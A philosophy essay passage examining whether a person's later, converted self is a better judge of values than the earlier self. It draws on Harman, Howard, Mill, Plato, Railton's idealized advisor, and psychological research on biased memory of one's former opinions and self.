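Harman thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a sign that it is the better one, since people are usually glad of a choice because it was better. She lists several exceptions, including gladness that comes from love for someone and gladness that comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Many converts' gladness seems to be of the second kind. Harman's closest example to conversion is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She imagines being content with what others would call her laziness and enjoying her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes, but she thinks this does not show that she should enlist.

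Philip Pettit worried that Harman's counterexamples cover only preferences that depend on whom the agent loves. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a narrower version. This seems too quick, because she explains the failure by arguing that new attachments justify new preferences, and the principle might still hold where no new attachment is involved.

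Some moral conversions may change a person's beliefs as well as their preferences. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, concluded that the slave trade had always been unjustifiable. If he had foreseen this judgement while still a captain, he would have foreseen a new belief as well as a new preference, and he would have had to ask whether he was going to reach that belief by learning.

Reflection for Desires is also hard to apply to conversions, because it covers only people who reasonably believe that they will be no worse at judging what is valuable. A person who fears corruption doubts this. The woman joining the community therefore has to settle the hard part of her problem, whether the year will damage her judgement, before she can apply the principle.

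### Looking at both choices

Harman's most disputed premise is that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Howard (2015) rejects it in *Transforming Others* and thinks parents who refuse the implant may be making the right decision. Deafness makes some possibilities harder to reach, but Howard argues that the lives it leaves open need not be worse than the ones it closes off. She adds that many members of the Deaf community object to the word "cure", partly because they do not think deafness needs one and partly because an implant does not give ordinary hearing.

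Harman's case against Reflection for Desires can survive this objection. She needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving Stevie deaf, and the example of the fourteen-year-old does not involve deafness. But she also concludes that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. That conclusion depends on the disputed premise. The young mother's example cannot support it, because her choice was at least better for the child she has.

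Howard mainly asks whether "you'll be glad I did it" can make parents' decisions for their children permissible. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental control as a wager that the child will eventually see its wisdom. To argue against relying on this later approval alone, Howard quotes a story about an old French circus clown from the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father could have foreseen his son's gratitude, it would not have justified breaking his legs.

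She also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who uses shock treatment to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. Rawls thinks it doesn't matter that the patient will later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Howard finds this too sweeping, because every value has some cause, and parents who insist on piano lessons help form the taste their child later thanks them for. She thinks it matters whether the treatment merely implanted the patient's approval or the patient can now give independent reasons for her values. The distinction is useful, but it won't exclude every bad conversion, since an articulate fanatic can give reasons too.

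Howard disagrees with Harman mainly about where the reasoning goes wrong. Harman attributes the error to the attachments behind the later preference, whereas Howard attributes it to considering only one of the options. Even the inference about the paper and the film works only because Harman assumes that she would regret going to the film. If she were choosing between the paper and an evening with an old friend, she might be glad either way. Her future gladness would then not help her choose, even though neither evening would transform her.

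Howard proposes that a decision is justified if the person it affects would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman had considered a similar principle and left open whether it was true. She thought some aversion might make people reasonably regret a better choice, just as love can make them reasonably glad of a worse one.

The clown would probably have been glad whichever choice his father made, so his case needs a slightly different comparison. His gladness about the broken legs may be what the philosopher Jon Elster called an adaptive preference, one that people form unconsciously to fit the options left to them. The father can recognise this danger even if he thinks clowning is the best profession in the world, because he breaks the boy's legs in order to narrow his future. If he refrains, he has no such reason to distrust his son's gladness,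 so he should refrain. Stevie, by contrast, could reasonably be glad of either decision, and Howard concludes that his parents must choose on grounds other than his future attitudes.

Most foreseeable conversions resemble Stevie's case more than the clown's. The woman will probably be glad whether she joins the community or stays out, so the comparison doesn't settle her choice. When the comparison does favour one option, much depends on the word "reasonably". A sect might please its members and frighten everyone who refuses to join with threats of damnation. People who join are glad, and many who refuse regret it for the rest of their lives. To keep this from counting in the sect's favour, one has to argue that the regret is unreasonable, which means judging the sect's teaching or its methods.

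Elster's idea helps because it lets someone distrust a preference without first deciding whether its object is good. It won't reveal every corruption, though, because a person's values can get worse while his options stay as wide as before. Mahler had been out of prison for about seventeen years when he began expressing right-wing views publicly, so it would be hard to explain those views as an adaptation to limited options.

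### Working out the values one already has

Deference is easier to justify when the later agent has the same values in a more detailed form. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that in such cases an agent should expect to gain by reflecting before acting. Their theorem parallels I. J. Good's older result that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes).

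London and Mohseni's agent starts with a roughly described option and then distinguishes ways of carrying it out. Suppose a woman values telling her brother an unwelcome truth at 10. On reflection, she sees that she could tell him in private or in front of the family, and she thinks she is equally likely to do either. She expects that after some thought she will value one of these at 14 and the other at 6, but she does not yet know which. The average is still 10, but after thinking about it she can pick the better one and get 14, so the expected gain from reflection is 4.

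In general, let *U*₀(*A*) be the present value of option *A*. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give to the two finer options, and let *q* be the probability she will then give to the first, supposing that she does *A*. London and Mohseni assume that

*U*₀(*A*) = E[*q* *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂],

where E means the average over everything she might discover. They call this the refinement reflection principle. It is a version of van Fraassen's idea for values, since it rules out expecting that reflection will make *A* look better or worse on average. They also assume that she thinks *u*₁ and *u*₂ might differ, and that *A* is the best option she now has, or tied for best. It follows that

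E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > *U*₀(*A*).

The proof is that the larger of two different numbers is greater than their weighted average, provided both have some weight. Someone who reflects before acting can choose the larger number instead of accepting the average. If reflection takes time and effort, and each round is worth less than the one before, she should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round justifies the time and effort.

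The result extends to some conflicts between people. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and think they can only split it or fight over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they value most.

This theory's assumptions rule out corruption. London and Mohseni say that they are modelling only more precise versions of commitments an agent already endorses, not experiences that transform people's preferences. They begin with an ideal agent who has evaluated every possible distinction, and they treat a real agent's values as a coarse part of that complete scheme. Reflection in this theory therefore fills in missing detail and never produces a later self who cares about something else.

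The refinement reflection principle does not by itself exclude corruption. Suppose the woman's reflection is worthless, and some random influence makes her value one way of telling her brother at 14 and the other at 6, although by her present values both are worth exactly 10. The average is still 10, so the formula holds, and the same calculation gives an expected gain of 4. But that gain exists only by her new valuations, since her present values rank the two options equally. The theorem gives her a reason to reflect only if she already thinks her later valuations will be better estimates of what she cares about now.

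That assumption is fairly natural for Clara, who came to think that honesty forbids misleading truths as well as lies. Even she has some reason for caution because, as Ammann argued, her idea of honesty could have developed in several other directions. Newton's case, when he was a captain, is harder. The theorem implies that he had good reason to work out what Christ's rule about treating others required of him. But he could have seen giving the captives' claims more weight as a change in his values rather than a clearer statement of them, and in that case the theorem would have given him no reason to welcome it.

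## Whether having held both sets of values makes the later agent a better judge

A later agent has held both sets of values, which gives it at least one clear advantage over the earlier one. Newton came to know how the slave trade looked to both a captain and an abolitionist, whereas in 1750, as a captain, he knew only the first view. People claim this advantage when they answer an argument by saying they used to think the same. It can't be decisive, because Mahler had it too, after years inside both the far left and the far right. But a convert might still be a better judge than someone who has never changed, and two well-known philosophical arguments depend on that idea.

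### Plato's philosopher

In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of gain. Each thinks his own life the most pleasant. The lover of gain sees no value in honour or learning unless they bring in money. The lover of honour thinks money vulgar and learning worthless. The philosopher regards the pleasures of the other two as necessities that he would gladly do without.

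They can't all be right, so Socrates looks for the best judge and proposes to choose him by experience, reason and argument. The philosopher has known the pleasures of food and profit since childhood. He also knows what honour is like, since people honour anyone who succeeds at what he sets out to do. The other two may go through life without ever enjoying the discovery of a truth. The philosopher is also the most practised at reasoning and argument. Sommerville (2019), in *Pleasure and the Divided Soul in Plato's Republic Book 9*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline it runs:

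1. The person who judges best by experience, and by reason and argument, gives the most reliable verdict.
2. The philosopher is that person.
3. The philosopher finds the pleasures of learning the most pleasant.
4. So the philosopher's life is the happiest.

The philosopher has less experience than step 2 requires. He has eaten dinners, handled money and received praise, but he has never lived for any of them. Much of a merchant's pleasure in a profitable sale comes from caring about profit, and a philosopher who makes the same sale to pay his rent will miss that part of the pleasure. A merchant who later took up philosophy would be a better judge, because he would have held both sets of values.

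Sommerville instead criticises the argument for appealing to authority. It gives listeners a reason to trust the philosopher's preference but does not explain why learning is more pleasant. Sommerville thinks Plato did this deliberately, because he was addressing lovers of honour, who respect reason but care more about a judge's standing than about his grounds. A philosopher would want to hear the grounds. The same criticism applies to a convert who says only that he has held both sets of values, because other people then have only his word. If he can explain what is better about his new values, they can assess the explanation for themselves, and it matters less that he once held the old ones.

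Plato also describes a judge who has not lived the life he judges. Earlier in Book IX, Socrates asks who could say whether a tyrant is happy. He chooses someone who has lived in the tyrant's house, has seen him without his public pomp and can enter his mind in thought. Plato evidently believed that close observation and a good understanding of people could together sometimes replace first-hand experience.

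### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Utilitarianism*. Critics called his view that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. If nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures clearly prefers one, and not out of a feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is far superior in quality. Mill thought it beyond question that people who know both ways of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. He discounted the contented fool's disagreement because the fool knows only one of the two.

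If the judges disagree, Mill treats the majority's verdict as final. He argues that the only way to compare two experiences, even to find out which of two pains is sharper, is to ask people who have had both. This is plausible for pains, partly because someone can feel one, then the other, then the first again, and remain much the same person throughout. But a convert usually holds one set of values and only remembers holding the other.

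The argument therefore requires a judge who has held both outlooks, remembers accurately the one he gave up, and can still feel its appeal. Mill states the first and third of these requirements when he asks for judges "equally acquainted with, and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying, both". He does not discuss memory, although anyone who can't live both ways at once has to rely on it. Theories that give authority to a fully informed version of a person require far more, since that version would have to know every life open to the person.

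### Judges who have lost the capacity

Mill discusses people who seem to be counterexamples. Many people start out with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble but sink into laziness and selfishness as they get older. They have experienced both ways of living and ended up with the lower one. Mill denies that they chose it over the higher. He writes that the capacity for nobler feelings is in most people "a very tender plant" that soon dies if their work and company give it no exercise. By the time these people devote themselves to the lower pleasures, they can no longer enjoy the higher ones, so they are no longer competent judges.

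Mill thus has a theory of corrupted judges. If it worked, it might explain why we should trust Newton's verdict on his past more than Mahler's. But it would be circular if the only evidence that someone had lost the capacity for higher pleasures was that he preferred lower ones.

Mill can partly avoid this circle, because he says the capacity is killed by hostile influences, lack of time and lack of opportunity. Suppose a clerk used to read poetry and now only plays cards. We can find out whether he works fourteen hours a day without first deciding whether poetry is better than cards. We can also test the capacity directly. If he can no longer tell a fine poem from a clumsy one, he has lost something, but if he can, and the fine one still moves him, he has kept the capacity and simply prefers cards. Giving him a month's holiday with some books would provide more evidence. Mill also claims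 that the capacity dies before people turn wholly to the lower pleasures, so evidence that they often turned first and lost the capacity afterwards would count against him.

The same tests must apply to people whose preferences Mill likes. A scholar who has spent forty years in libraries may have lost the ability to enjoy dancing or an idle afternoon. By Mill's own rule, he is then no more qualified than the exhausted clerk to compare the two kinds of pleasure. Mill says that many people have "broken down" in trying to combine both, so people equally open to both are probably rare. He doubts whether any of them ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", but he offers no evidence. If one of them did choose the lower pleasure, Mill could say that the person was not calm, or that he acted from weakness, since Mill thinks people often choose a nearer pleasure that they know to be worse.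 Such explanations are sometimes true, but a defender of Mill who looks for them only when a judge prefers the lower pleasure is assuming his conclusion.

Losing a capacity isn't always a change for the worse. A man who gave up gambling years ago may no longer feel any thrill at the tables. He is now a poor judge of what gambling is like, but he is probably better off, and nobody would call him corrupt. Mill's condition can therefore rule people out as judges between two ways of life, but it takes a separate argument to show that their values have become worse.

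The condition is harder to meet for values than for pleasures, because caring about something is a large part of feeling its appeal. Someone who has entirely stopped valuing chastity for its own sake can't feel its appeal as he once did. So the more complete a conversion is, the less able the convert may be to compare his old values with his new ones. But some people keep a sense of what they gave up. A hymn may still move a lapsed believer, and a soldier turned pacifist may still miss the comradeship of his unit. They are better placed to compare the two sets of values than converts who can't imagine what they saw in their old lives.

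### People who change back

Suppose the woman who was thinking of joining a religious community joins, stays for ten years, then leaves and takes up her old values again. She seems an even better judge than an ordinary convert, because she can check her memory of secular life against her present experience of it. Her return also shows that the community did not destroy her capacity for that life.

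But her second conversion raises the same difficulties in reverse. She now has to rely on memory for her life in the community, and she may no longer feel the appeal of its faith. Her approval of leaving should also count for less, as any other convert's approval should. Experience cannot settle a disagreement between her and a friend who joined in the same year and stayed, since both have held both outlooks. She may have left because she found a flaw in the teaching or because her parents offered her a house if she came home, and her friend may have stayed because the life is good or because she had nowhere else to go.

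Mill would resolve such disagreements by counting judges. But the count depends on how easy it is to leave each way of life, as well as on how good each one is. Consider only people who have lived both inside and outside the community. Suppose that each year 10% of those outside go back in, and 2% of those inside leave. The numbers settle when

10% × (share outside) = 2% × (share inside),

so five sixths of these people, or 83%, end up inside. Now suppose the community starts to cut leavers off from their children, and the yearly rate of leaving falls to 0.5%. The share inside rises to about 95%. By Mill's count the judges have become more favourable to the community, even though life there has become worse. If leaving is impossible, everyone who has tried both ends up inside and the verdict is unanimous, as it is among Paul's vampires.

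Mill would answer that he is counting preferences, and that someone who stays for fear of losing her children doesn't prefer the life. That is a good answer if she knows she doesn't prefer it and is free to say so. But after some years she may have adjusted to staying, and then even an honest survey would count her in favour. The majority view of experienced people is better evidence when they can easily move either way. People who have lived in both towns and villages, and could easily afford either, can give a newcomer good evidence about which is more pleasant. Moral and religious conversions are rarely so easy to reverse.

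### Testimony from people who have changed

Paul's account of transformative experience seems to strengthen the later agent's claim. She argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can't know in advance what motherhood would be like for her, just as a person who has never seen colour can't know what seeing red is like. The woman therefore can't choose rationally by imagining motherhood. If this is right, an earlier agent facing such a change lacks knowledge that the later agent has.

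But the later agent also lacks some relevant experience. As Harman notes in her 2015 reply to Paul, each person knows from the inside only the life she has lived. A woman who had a child at thirty remembers being childless at twenty-five, but she has no experience of being childless at fifty, with the work and friendships that would have filled the years between. Similarly, converts know their old values only as they were when they gave them up, often when they were young, and not as they would have developed over another thirty years.

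Harman also thinks that outsiders can know more than Paul allows. Before she became a parent, she had some parental feelings for a sister seven years younger. She had also watched a close friend care for a new baby and seen what parenthood was like for her own parents. Loving her child felt much as she had expected. She admits that she is only one person, but one case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can know in advance. Like the observer in the tyrant's house, she had learned about a life by living close to it.

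Harman also argues that people can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. She imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and is glad to have opened it. They don't seem deluded, and their lives seem to her more fulfilling. In a second version, people report a horrible experience and seem to stay less happy afterward. She concludes that she can rationally open the first box and leave the second shut.

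Harman has evidence about the first box that Paul's human lacks about the vampire's bite, though the two cases may look alike. She hears that people are glad they opened the box, and she can also see how their lives are going and judge this by standards she already has. Suppose the people who opened the box had dropped their friends and lost interest in their work, but said they had never felt so fulfilled. Harman would then have to decide whether they had discovered something or the box had damaged them, and their testimony could not settle it. An earlier agent considering a large value change is often in this position. It can rely on the later agent's testimony most safely where the two still agree about much of what makes a life go well.

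A mother's gladness about her son may reflect only her love for him, so Harman advises listeners to ask what her judgement is based on. The same question is useful with converts. A man who says he would not be the person he is today without the party has given no reason to join it, because members of any party could say this. If he says he was lonely and the members looked after him when he was ill, a listener can ask whether this is true and whether another group, such as a choir, would have helped him as much.

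Harman mentions other ways such testimony can go wrong. People with a "sour grapes" attitude play down the good things in the life they did not have, while people who think the grass is always greener exaggerate them. These errors run in opposite directions, so a listener can't correct for them by always discounting the testimony.

### Remembering former opinions

A convert also needs to remember accurately what he used to think. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this even over short periods. In a study published in 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high-school students for their opinions on a list of social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools racially. A week or two later they put students who shared a view on busing into small discussion groups, each with a confederate who had prepared arguments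 for the opposite view. The students' opinions moved strongly in the confederate's direction.

The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered their answers well. Those who had changed their minds recalled their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had really been, so they barely noticed how far a single discussion had moved them.

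The political scientist Gregory Markus reported a similar pattern in 1986, using a survey that had interviewed the same Americans in 1973 and 1982. In the second interview, people had to recall where they had stood on various political questions in 1973. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to the answers they had actually given in 1973. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* calls the underlying mistake the "direct-access fallacy", the belief that one can retrieve past attitudes unaltered. People tend instead to infer how they felt before from how they feel now.

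This weakens the later agent's claim to have known both sides. A student who moved from supporting busing to opposing it, and who recalls having always been doubtful, no longer remembers the view he was supposed to compare with his present one. If someone asked him how a real supporter saw the case for busing, he would describe how it looks to a doubter.

This error would lead people to say they had remained the same, as Mahler insisted he had. He may still have been right, and Fischer found a good deal of continuity in his politics without relying on his word, but Mahler's feeling of continuity adds little to that evidence. Newton, by contrast, remembered a large change. He recalled having no scruples about the trade as a captain, although an abolitionist might have liked to remember some early doubts. He also warned his readers that his memory was unreliable in places.

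The students changed one opinion in an afternoon, and most conversions are more dramatic. People who know they have converted are unlikely to forget it, but they might make the opposite mistake and remember their earlier selves as more different, or worse, than they were.

### Rating one's former self

Anne Wilson and Michael Ross tested a theory of this kind in *From chump to champ* (2001). They proposed that people maintain a good opinion of themselves partly by criticising their past selves. If so, people should be harsher about their distant past selves than their recent ones, and harsher about the qualities they care about most. In two of the six studies, participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves.

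That could mean that the participants had improved. Another study tested this by comparing what people said in retrospect with ratings they had made at the time. Those earlier ratings showed no actual improvement, but people still thought they had got better. In two further studies, people saw more improvement in themselves than in acquaintances or siblings over the same period. Maturing with age doesn't easily explain this difference, since the acquaintances and siblings had aged too. The last study supported the predictions about distance in time and important qualities.

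This theory covers a convert's old values because he may have held them decades ago and they concern qualities that matter a great deal to his opinion of himself. If the theory is right, he would probably look down on his earlier self even if he had not improved.

The later evidence is mixed. *Cultural Discrepancies in Self-Appraisals* points out that Wilson and Ross's participants were Western, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. *Change Over Time* reports an attempt to repeat the findings in which people rated themselves, an acquaintance and someone close to them, as they were now and as they had been three and a half months earlier. Their ratings of each person were the same for both times, even when the researcher made the earlier date seem further away. This is some evidence against the theory, but a few months may be too short to test a claim about distant selves.

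FORRT's *It feels like yesterday*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers the related idea that people protect their self-regard by feeling close to past successes and far from past failures. In a large retest published in 2016, people who thought about their best grade felt slightly closer to it. If the feeling protects self-regard, one might expect its strength to vary with self-esteem, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this (*F*(1, 3131) = 1.98, *p* = .160). If self-esteem made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 16% of the time.

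In *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024) explain why people criticize their past selves without appealing to a wish to look good. They assume that, among people in general, good qualities are more common than bad ones and bad qualities are more varied. The qualities a person shares with her earlier self are therefore likely to be good, while the differences are more likely to include something bad. Someone who thinks about how she has changed is looking for differences, so they predict that she will tend to find faults in her earlier self.

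If this explanation is correct, a modest and honest convert can make the same error as a vain one. Asking him how he has changed invites him to list what was wrong with him before. It might be better to also ask what he has kept and what he used to do well.

People tend to remember their old opinions as too similar to their present ones, but they also judge their old selves too harshly. Psychologists have suggested that both errors arise because people reconstruct the past from the present, using their beliefs about how they have changed. Someone who thinks her opinion has been stable will recall the old one as much like the new one, while someone who thinks she has improved will recall a worse person than she was. Converts usually believe they have improved a great deal, and many groups encourage this by teaching new members to describe their former lives as darkness. So a convert may be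 more likely to exaggerate how bad he was than to forget that he changed.

None of these experiments shows that any particular conversion was a mistake. People who have really improved can describe their earlier selves as harshly as people who only imagine they have, and someone who exaggerates how bad he was may still have been bad. Newton bought and sold people, and he could condemn that without any hindsight bias. The research only makes a convert's low opinion of his earlier self weaker evidence that the earlier self deserved it.

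Converts can also correct for some of these errors by rereading their old letters and diaries, which show what they thought before they had a conversion to justify. A convert could also write out the case for his old view and show it to people who still hold it. If they recognise their own reasons in it, he has probably remembered them fairly. If they find a caricature, his claim to have known both sides is much weaker, however long he held their view.

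### When the question is moral

Even a judge with a perfect memory and an equal capacity for both ways of life would not necessarily be an authority on which is morally better. Gibbs (1986) compares the arguments of Plato and Mill and observes that both judge lives only by how pleasant they are, leaving aside which is nobler or morally better. Mill expressly tells his judges to disregard any feeling of moral obligation.

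Having been both a slave-ship captain and a clergyman, Newton was well placed to say which life was more agreeable, but his readers wanted to know whether the slave trade was wrong. He could have been right to condemn it even if he had enjoyed the captain's life more. It would also be strange to require that he still feel the trade's appeal, since nobody would trust his pamphlet more on learning that he was sometimes tempted to return to the trade.

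Newton's life also shows that even the most relevant experience can do little on its own. He had lived in near-slavery in Guinea, which brought him much closer to the captives' position than the merchants who employed him ever came, yet he went on to command slave ships. When he later began to give the captives' claims more weight, his experience became useful because he could tell the public what happened on the ships.

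*Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (Harman 2019) argues that people can gain moral knowledge from what others tell them. If so, a slave-ship captain could have learned from an abolitionist that the trade was wrong, provided the captain had good reason to trust him. The abolitionist need not have been a former trader. A former trader would know more about thumbscrews and how captains excuse themselves, but someone who had never gone to sea could be just as reliable on whether it is wrong to buy and sell people.

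Experience of both outlooks matters more when a moral disagreement depends on what it is like to live by them. If a society has moved from chastity to sexual freedom, people who lived under both could say how much fear and shame the old rules caused, and whether the new ones left many people lonely. Their evidence should matter to anyone who defended either set of rules as a way to make people happy. But someone who values chastity for its own sake could accept all this evidence and still think the society had changed for the worse.

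## Whether more knowledge gives the later agent authority

A later agent may have experienced both outlooks. It has usually learned more facts as well, and its admirers tend to say that it has become more enlightened. If enlightenment made people better judges of values in general, an enlightened agent's rejection of an old value would be good evidence that the value was mistaken. This would supply the premise that the argument from Newton's change of heart lacked.

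### What enlightenment might consist of

A person might be more enlightened because she knows more facts, reasons better, imagines things more vividly or has more sympathy for others. People can recognise better information and better reasoning without taking a moral side. A slave merchant and an abolitionist could agree on how to count the deaths on a voyage, even if they disagreed about how much those deaths mattered. They could also agree about simple faults in reasoning. Carlsmith describes a woman who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays $10 each time she exchanges her ticket for one she prefers, after three exchanges she has her original ticket back and is $30 poorer. She can see that something is wrong with her preferences without deciding which city is best.

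Better imagination is harder to define. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man called Denny can buy a grand piano or give the $10,000 to a malaria charity, where it would probably save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. But if he pictured twenty years of music at home, he might buy the piano, and anyone who tells him to picture the lives instead has already decided which matters more. Telling him to imagine everything equally vividly doesn't help much, because nobody can picture a thousand deaths a thousand times as vividly as one. Vividness can also mislead. A patient who imagines every stage of an operation she needs may refuse it.

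Sympathy in the sense of knowing accurately what other people feel is a kind of factual knowledge, and a skilled torturer may have a good deal of it. But if sympathy means caring about what they feel, an agent that gains it has already changed its values, and someone who thinks pity is a weakness would call that change corruption. So anyone who trusts the older Newton because he had become more sympathetic is assuming part of what they are trying to prove.

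### Railton's fully informed advisor

Several philosophers have tried to base a theory of value mainly on knowledge and good reasoning. They give authority to the judgements of an *idealised self*, a hypothetical version of an agent with full information, clear reasoning or other improvements. Richard Brandt, for example, called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic.

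The best-known version is Peter Railton's, in *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted 2003), which is about what is good for a person, not what is morally right. Railton gives the details of the idealisation in another paper from the same year, *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of the laws of nature and of her own body, mind, history and circumstances. She also stops making mistakes about how to achieve her ends. The result is A+. Roughly, the things that are good for A are those that A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find herself in A's position.

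His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country. Lonnie longs for a tall glass of milk and thinks it will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice, and that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help, although Lonnie would find them unpleasant, so Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want them. His advice corrects Lonnie's false belief about the illness and, with it, his mistaken choice of means. Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, and he would have accepted the advice if he had understood his illness.

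Railton has good reason to ask what A+ wants for A rather than for herself. A+ already has all the information, so she doesn't want any more, but A may badly need some. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for herself, A would have nothing to gain by learning. Philosophers call this sort of mistake the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents his formula as an attempt to escape it. Of the theorists Murphy (1999) compares, only Railton appeals to a desire about what to desire.

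Railton admits that A+ may still be unable to set aside her new desires when she advises A, so informing her could disturb what it was meant to measure. Real converts have the same trouble, and when asked what their earlier selves should have done, they may report what they want now. A listener who follows Railton's method would ask them what would have suited the person they used to be.

Other people may not like the answer to that question. Railton does not assume that everyone has the same basic interests, and he accepts that some people may be made so that they need rather unattractive things to flourish. A fully informed slave captain might therefore learn that the trade was good for him. To reach moral rightness, Railton adds a further step, which is to consider what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. The captives' interests count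 fully only after that step. The step comes from Railton's understanding of what morality is, and the captain could know everything that A+ knows without caring about it.

### Whether one mind could compare all those lives

A+ has to know what every life open to A would be like. Rosati (1995) calls such a figure an "Ideal Advisor" and notes that theories of this kind are meant to provide a way to compare lives that seem to have no common measure. She and David Sobel both doubted that any advisor could compare them.

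Sobel's 1994 argument concerns an advisor who must experience a life to know what it is like. If she lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them, each will change how she experiences the next. Sobel's example, which he repeats in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is a first kiss. After several kisses, she could no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody does. If she instead forgets each life before she starts the next, she can experience every first kiss as a first, but the verdicts she reaches in different lives may conflict, and it is unclear which should settle the matter.

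Rosati argues that the problem involves character as well as memory. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

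Rosati also doubts that A would have any reason to listen to the advisor. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts people when a friend lists their faults. But if A has no empathy, the advisor's concern for those people may mean nothing to her. Norlin compares A to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

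Most of the defenders' replies lower the standard the advisor must meet. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to advisors who know everything about A's options, and that a theory requiring only what A herself is capable of knowing might survive them. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the responses to it, Gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument works only if the advisor must never make a mistake. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and nobody needs to have lived both lives to know that a day with a good book is better than a day of being attacked by baboons. Beaulieu's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the higher standard. It argues that an advisor with a good enough memory could appreciate very different outlooks, and that the advisor has to take A's personal ideals into account because A can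 treat them as part of what motivates her.

These replies seem good enough for Lonnie, since Lonnie-Plus can know that milk will make him ill without living every possible version of the afternoon. The replies work less well for a conversion, because the two lives then appeal to people who care about different things, and an imperfect comparison is likely to go wrong in such a case. An advisor who may have forgotten how the old life looked from inside is in much the same position as a well-informed convert. Her verdict is useful evidence about both lives, but it can't be the standard for judging which one was better.

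### What extra knowledge is supposed to achieve

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has reason to repair a faulty watch before reading it, because the time is independent of the watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and repairing the watch would be pointless. Enoch thinks that theories of the idealised self have this problem. Their supporters usually say that an agent's attitudes make things valuable for that agent. If so, it is unclear why anyone should improve the agent before consulting its attitudes.

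One could answer that the improved attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch replies that this looks like adjusting the theory to fit answers its supporters had already accepted on other grounds. He allows that the theory is more defensible if its supporters openly propose it as a revision of how people now think about value.

Sobel offers a different justification, using the example of a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time, and vary the order. He could do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each ice cream, and her own liking then determines her favourite.

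In Sobel's view, information does the same for desires generally, because a desire based on a mistake is not really a desire for the thing as it is. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. We can call his concern mistaken without claiming that puppies have a value independent of anyone's attitudes. The title of Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, indicates that he did not accept Sobel's answer.

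Sobel's justification seems to support only one sort of improvement, though it supports that one well. It gives a subjectivist a reason to want Alfred to know what the robot is, but not a reason to make him more compassionate or to accept whatever other changes in his character might happen while he learns about robots.

A moral realist can answer Enoch more easily, because she believes there is an independent truth for the improved agent to discover. But she has to show that learning more facts makes people better at discovering it, and a moral judgement is harder to check independently than a repaired watch.

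### Who chooses the improvements

People who agree that an agent should be idealised still have to choose how. Carlsmith, who once favoured this kind of theory, considers three ways of making the choice and finds problems with all of them.

Full information may leave an agent with the same conflicts between values that she started with, even though she would have nothing left to learn from the world. That completeness makes it seem a natural standard for choosing which later self has authority, and one that might not depend on the agent. But if a woman values both loyalty and fairness for their own sake, and can't work out from the facts she knows now which should give way, it is hard to see why the remaining facts would settle it. A procedure for settling the conflict would have to include a rule for how much weight to give to consistency, strong intuitions or simple principles, and a subjectivist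 thinks no facts about the world determine what that rule should be.

The agent could instead be judged by whatever kind of reflection she now trusts. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about loyalty and fairness. She may also trust a bad method. Someone might prefer to fix his beliefs for good at eighteen and never hear another argument, and if his own preference settled the matter, he could not be making a mistake.

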